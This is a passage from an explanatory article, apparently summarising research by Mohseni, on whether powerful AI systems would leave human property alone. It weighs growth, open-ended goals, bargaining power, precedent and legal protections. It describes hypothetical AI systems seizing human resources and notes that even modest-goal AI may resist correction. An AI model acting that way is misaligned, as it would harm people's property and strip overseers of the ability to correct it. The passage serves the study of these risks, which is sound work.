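| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Growth therefore makes it easier for an AI that cares somewhat about humans to support them. Mohseni objects that growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to support humans, since even a tiny share is worth taking if the AI loses nothing by taking it. Humans also need some food, land and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

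But a small share also makes the precedent argument stronger. If humans hold a thousandth of all resources, the AI systems in the earlier example would leave them alone as long as they saw more than a 1 in 600 chance that robbing them would lead to a wave of robberies. It would be hard for the AI systems to be that sure the robberies would stop with humans, unless the line between humans and AI systems was very clear.

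*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, while one that needed human output would avoid destroying it. Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave humans alone if it could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI with an open-ended goal, such as running as many computations as possible, could always use more land and energy.

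Mohseni also tested thousands of combinations of assumptions by computer. Where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do humans a lot of harm, the median alignment humans needed was 0.98 if resources became more valuable to the AI as its capability grew, and 0.51 if they didn't. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, but they suggest that limiting what AI systems want could help humans almost as much as making the systems care about them. Limiting an AI's wants wouldn't be enough for humans who also want to be able to correct it, since even an AI with modest goals may resist correction.

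### What the answer depends on

If AI systems have goals that more resources would not advance, they give up little or nothing by leaving human property alone. A modest amount of care for humans, or a slight fear of making property rights less secure, could then be enough to keep them from taking it. If their goals are open-ended, so that more resources always help, human property's safety depends much more on the other assumptions.

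Having several independent AI systems instead of one can both help and hurt humans. A single system has no others to restrain it, so humans are protected only if it cares about them a lot. Several systems might restrain each other, but each one that cares about humans would prefer that another system support them. Mohseni shows that the more generous systems grow more slowly because they keep less, so one well-aligned system among many is not enough to protect humans.

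Several wary AI systems protect humans only if the systems can't easily treat human property as a separate category. Humans might make that separation harder by holding the same shares and bonds as AI systems, under the same laws. This would help against outright seizure, but a tax law can treat owners differently even when they hold identical shares, and rising energy prices don't depend on legal categories.

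The last assumption is about who writes and enforces those laws, which humans do now. They could use this role to make AI systems accept terms that would be hard to change later. Mohseni advises doing this while humans can still halt the development of more independent AI, because terms made later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. People who could no longer reward or punish AI systems would then depend on the earlier terms holding.
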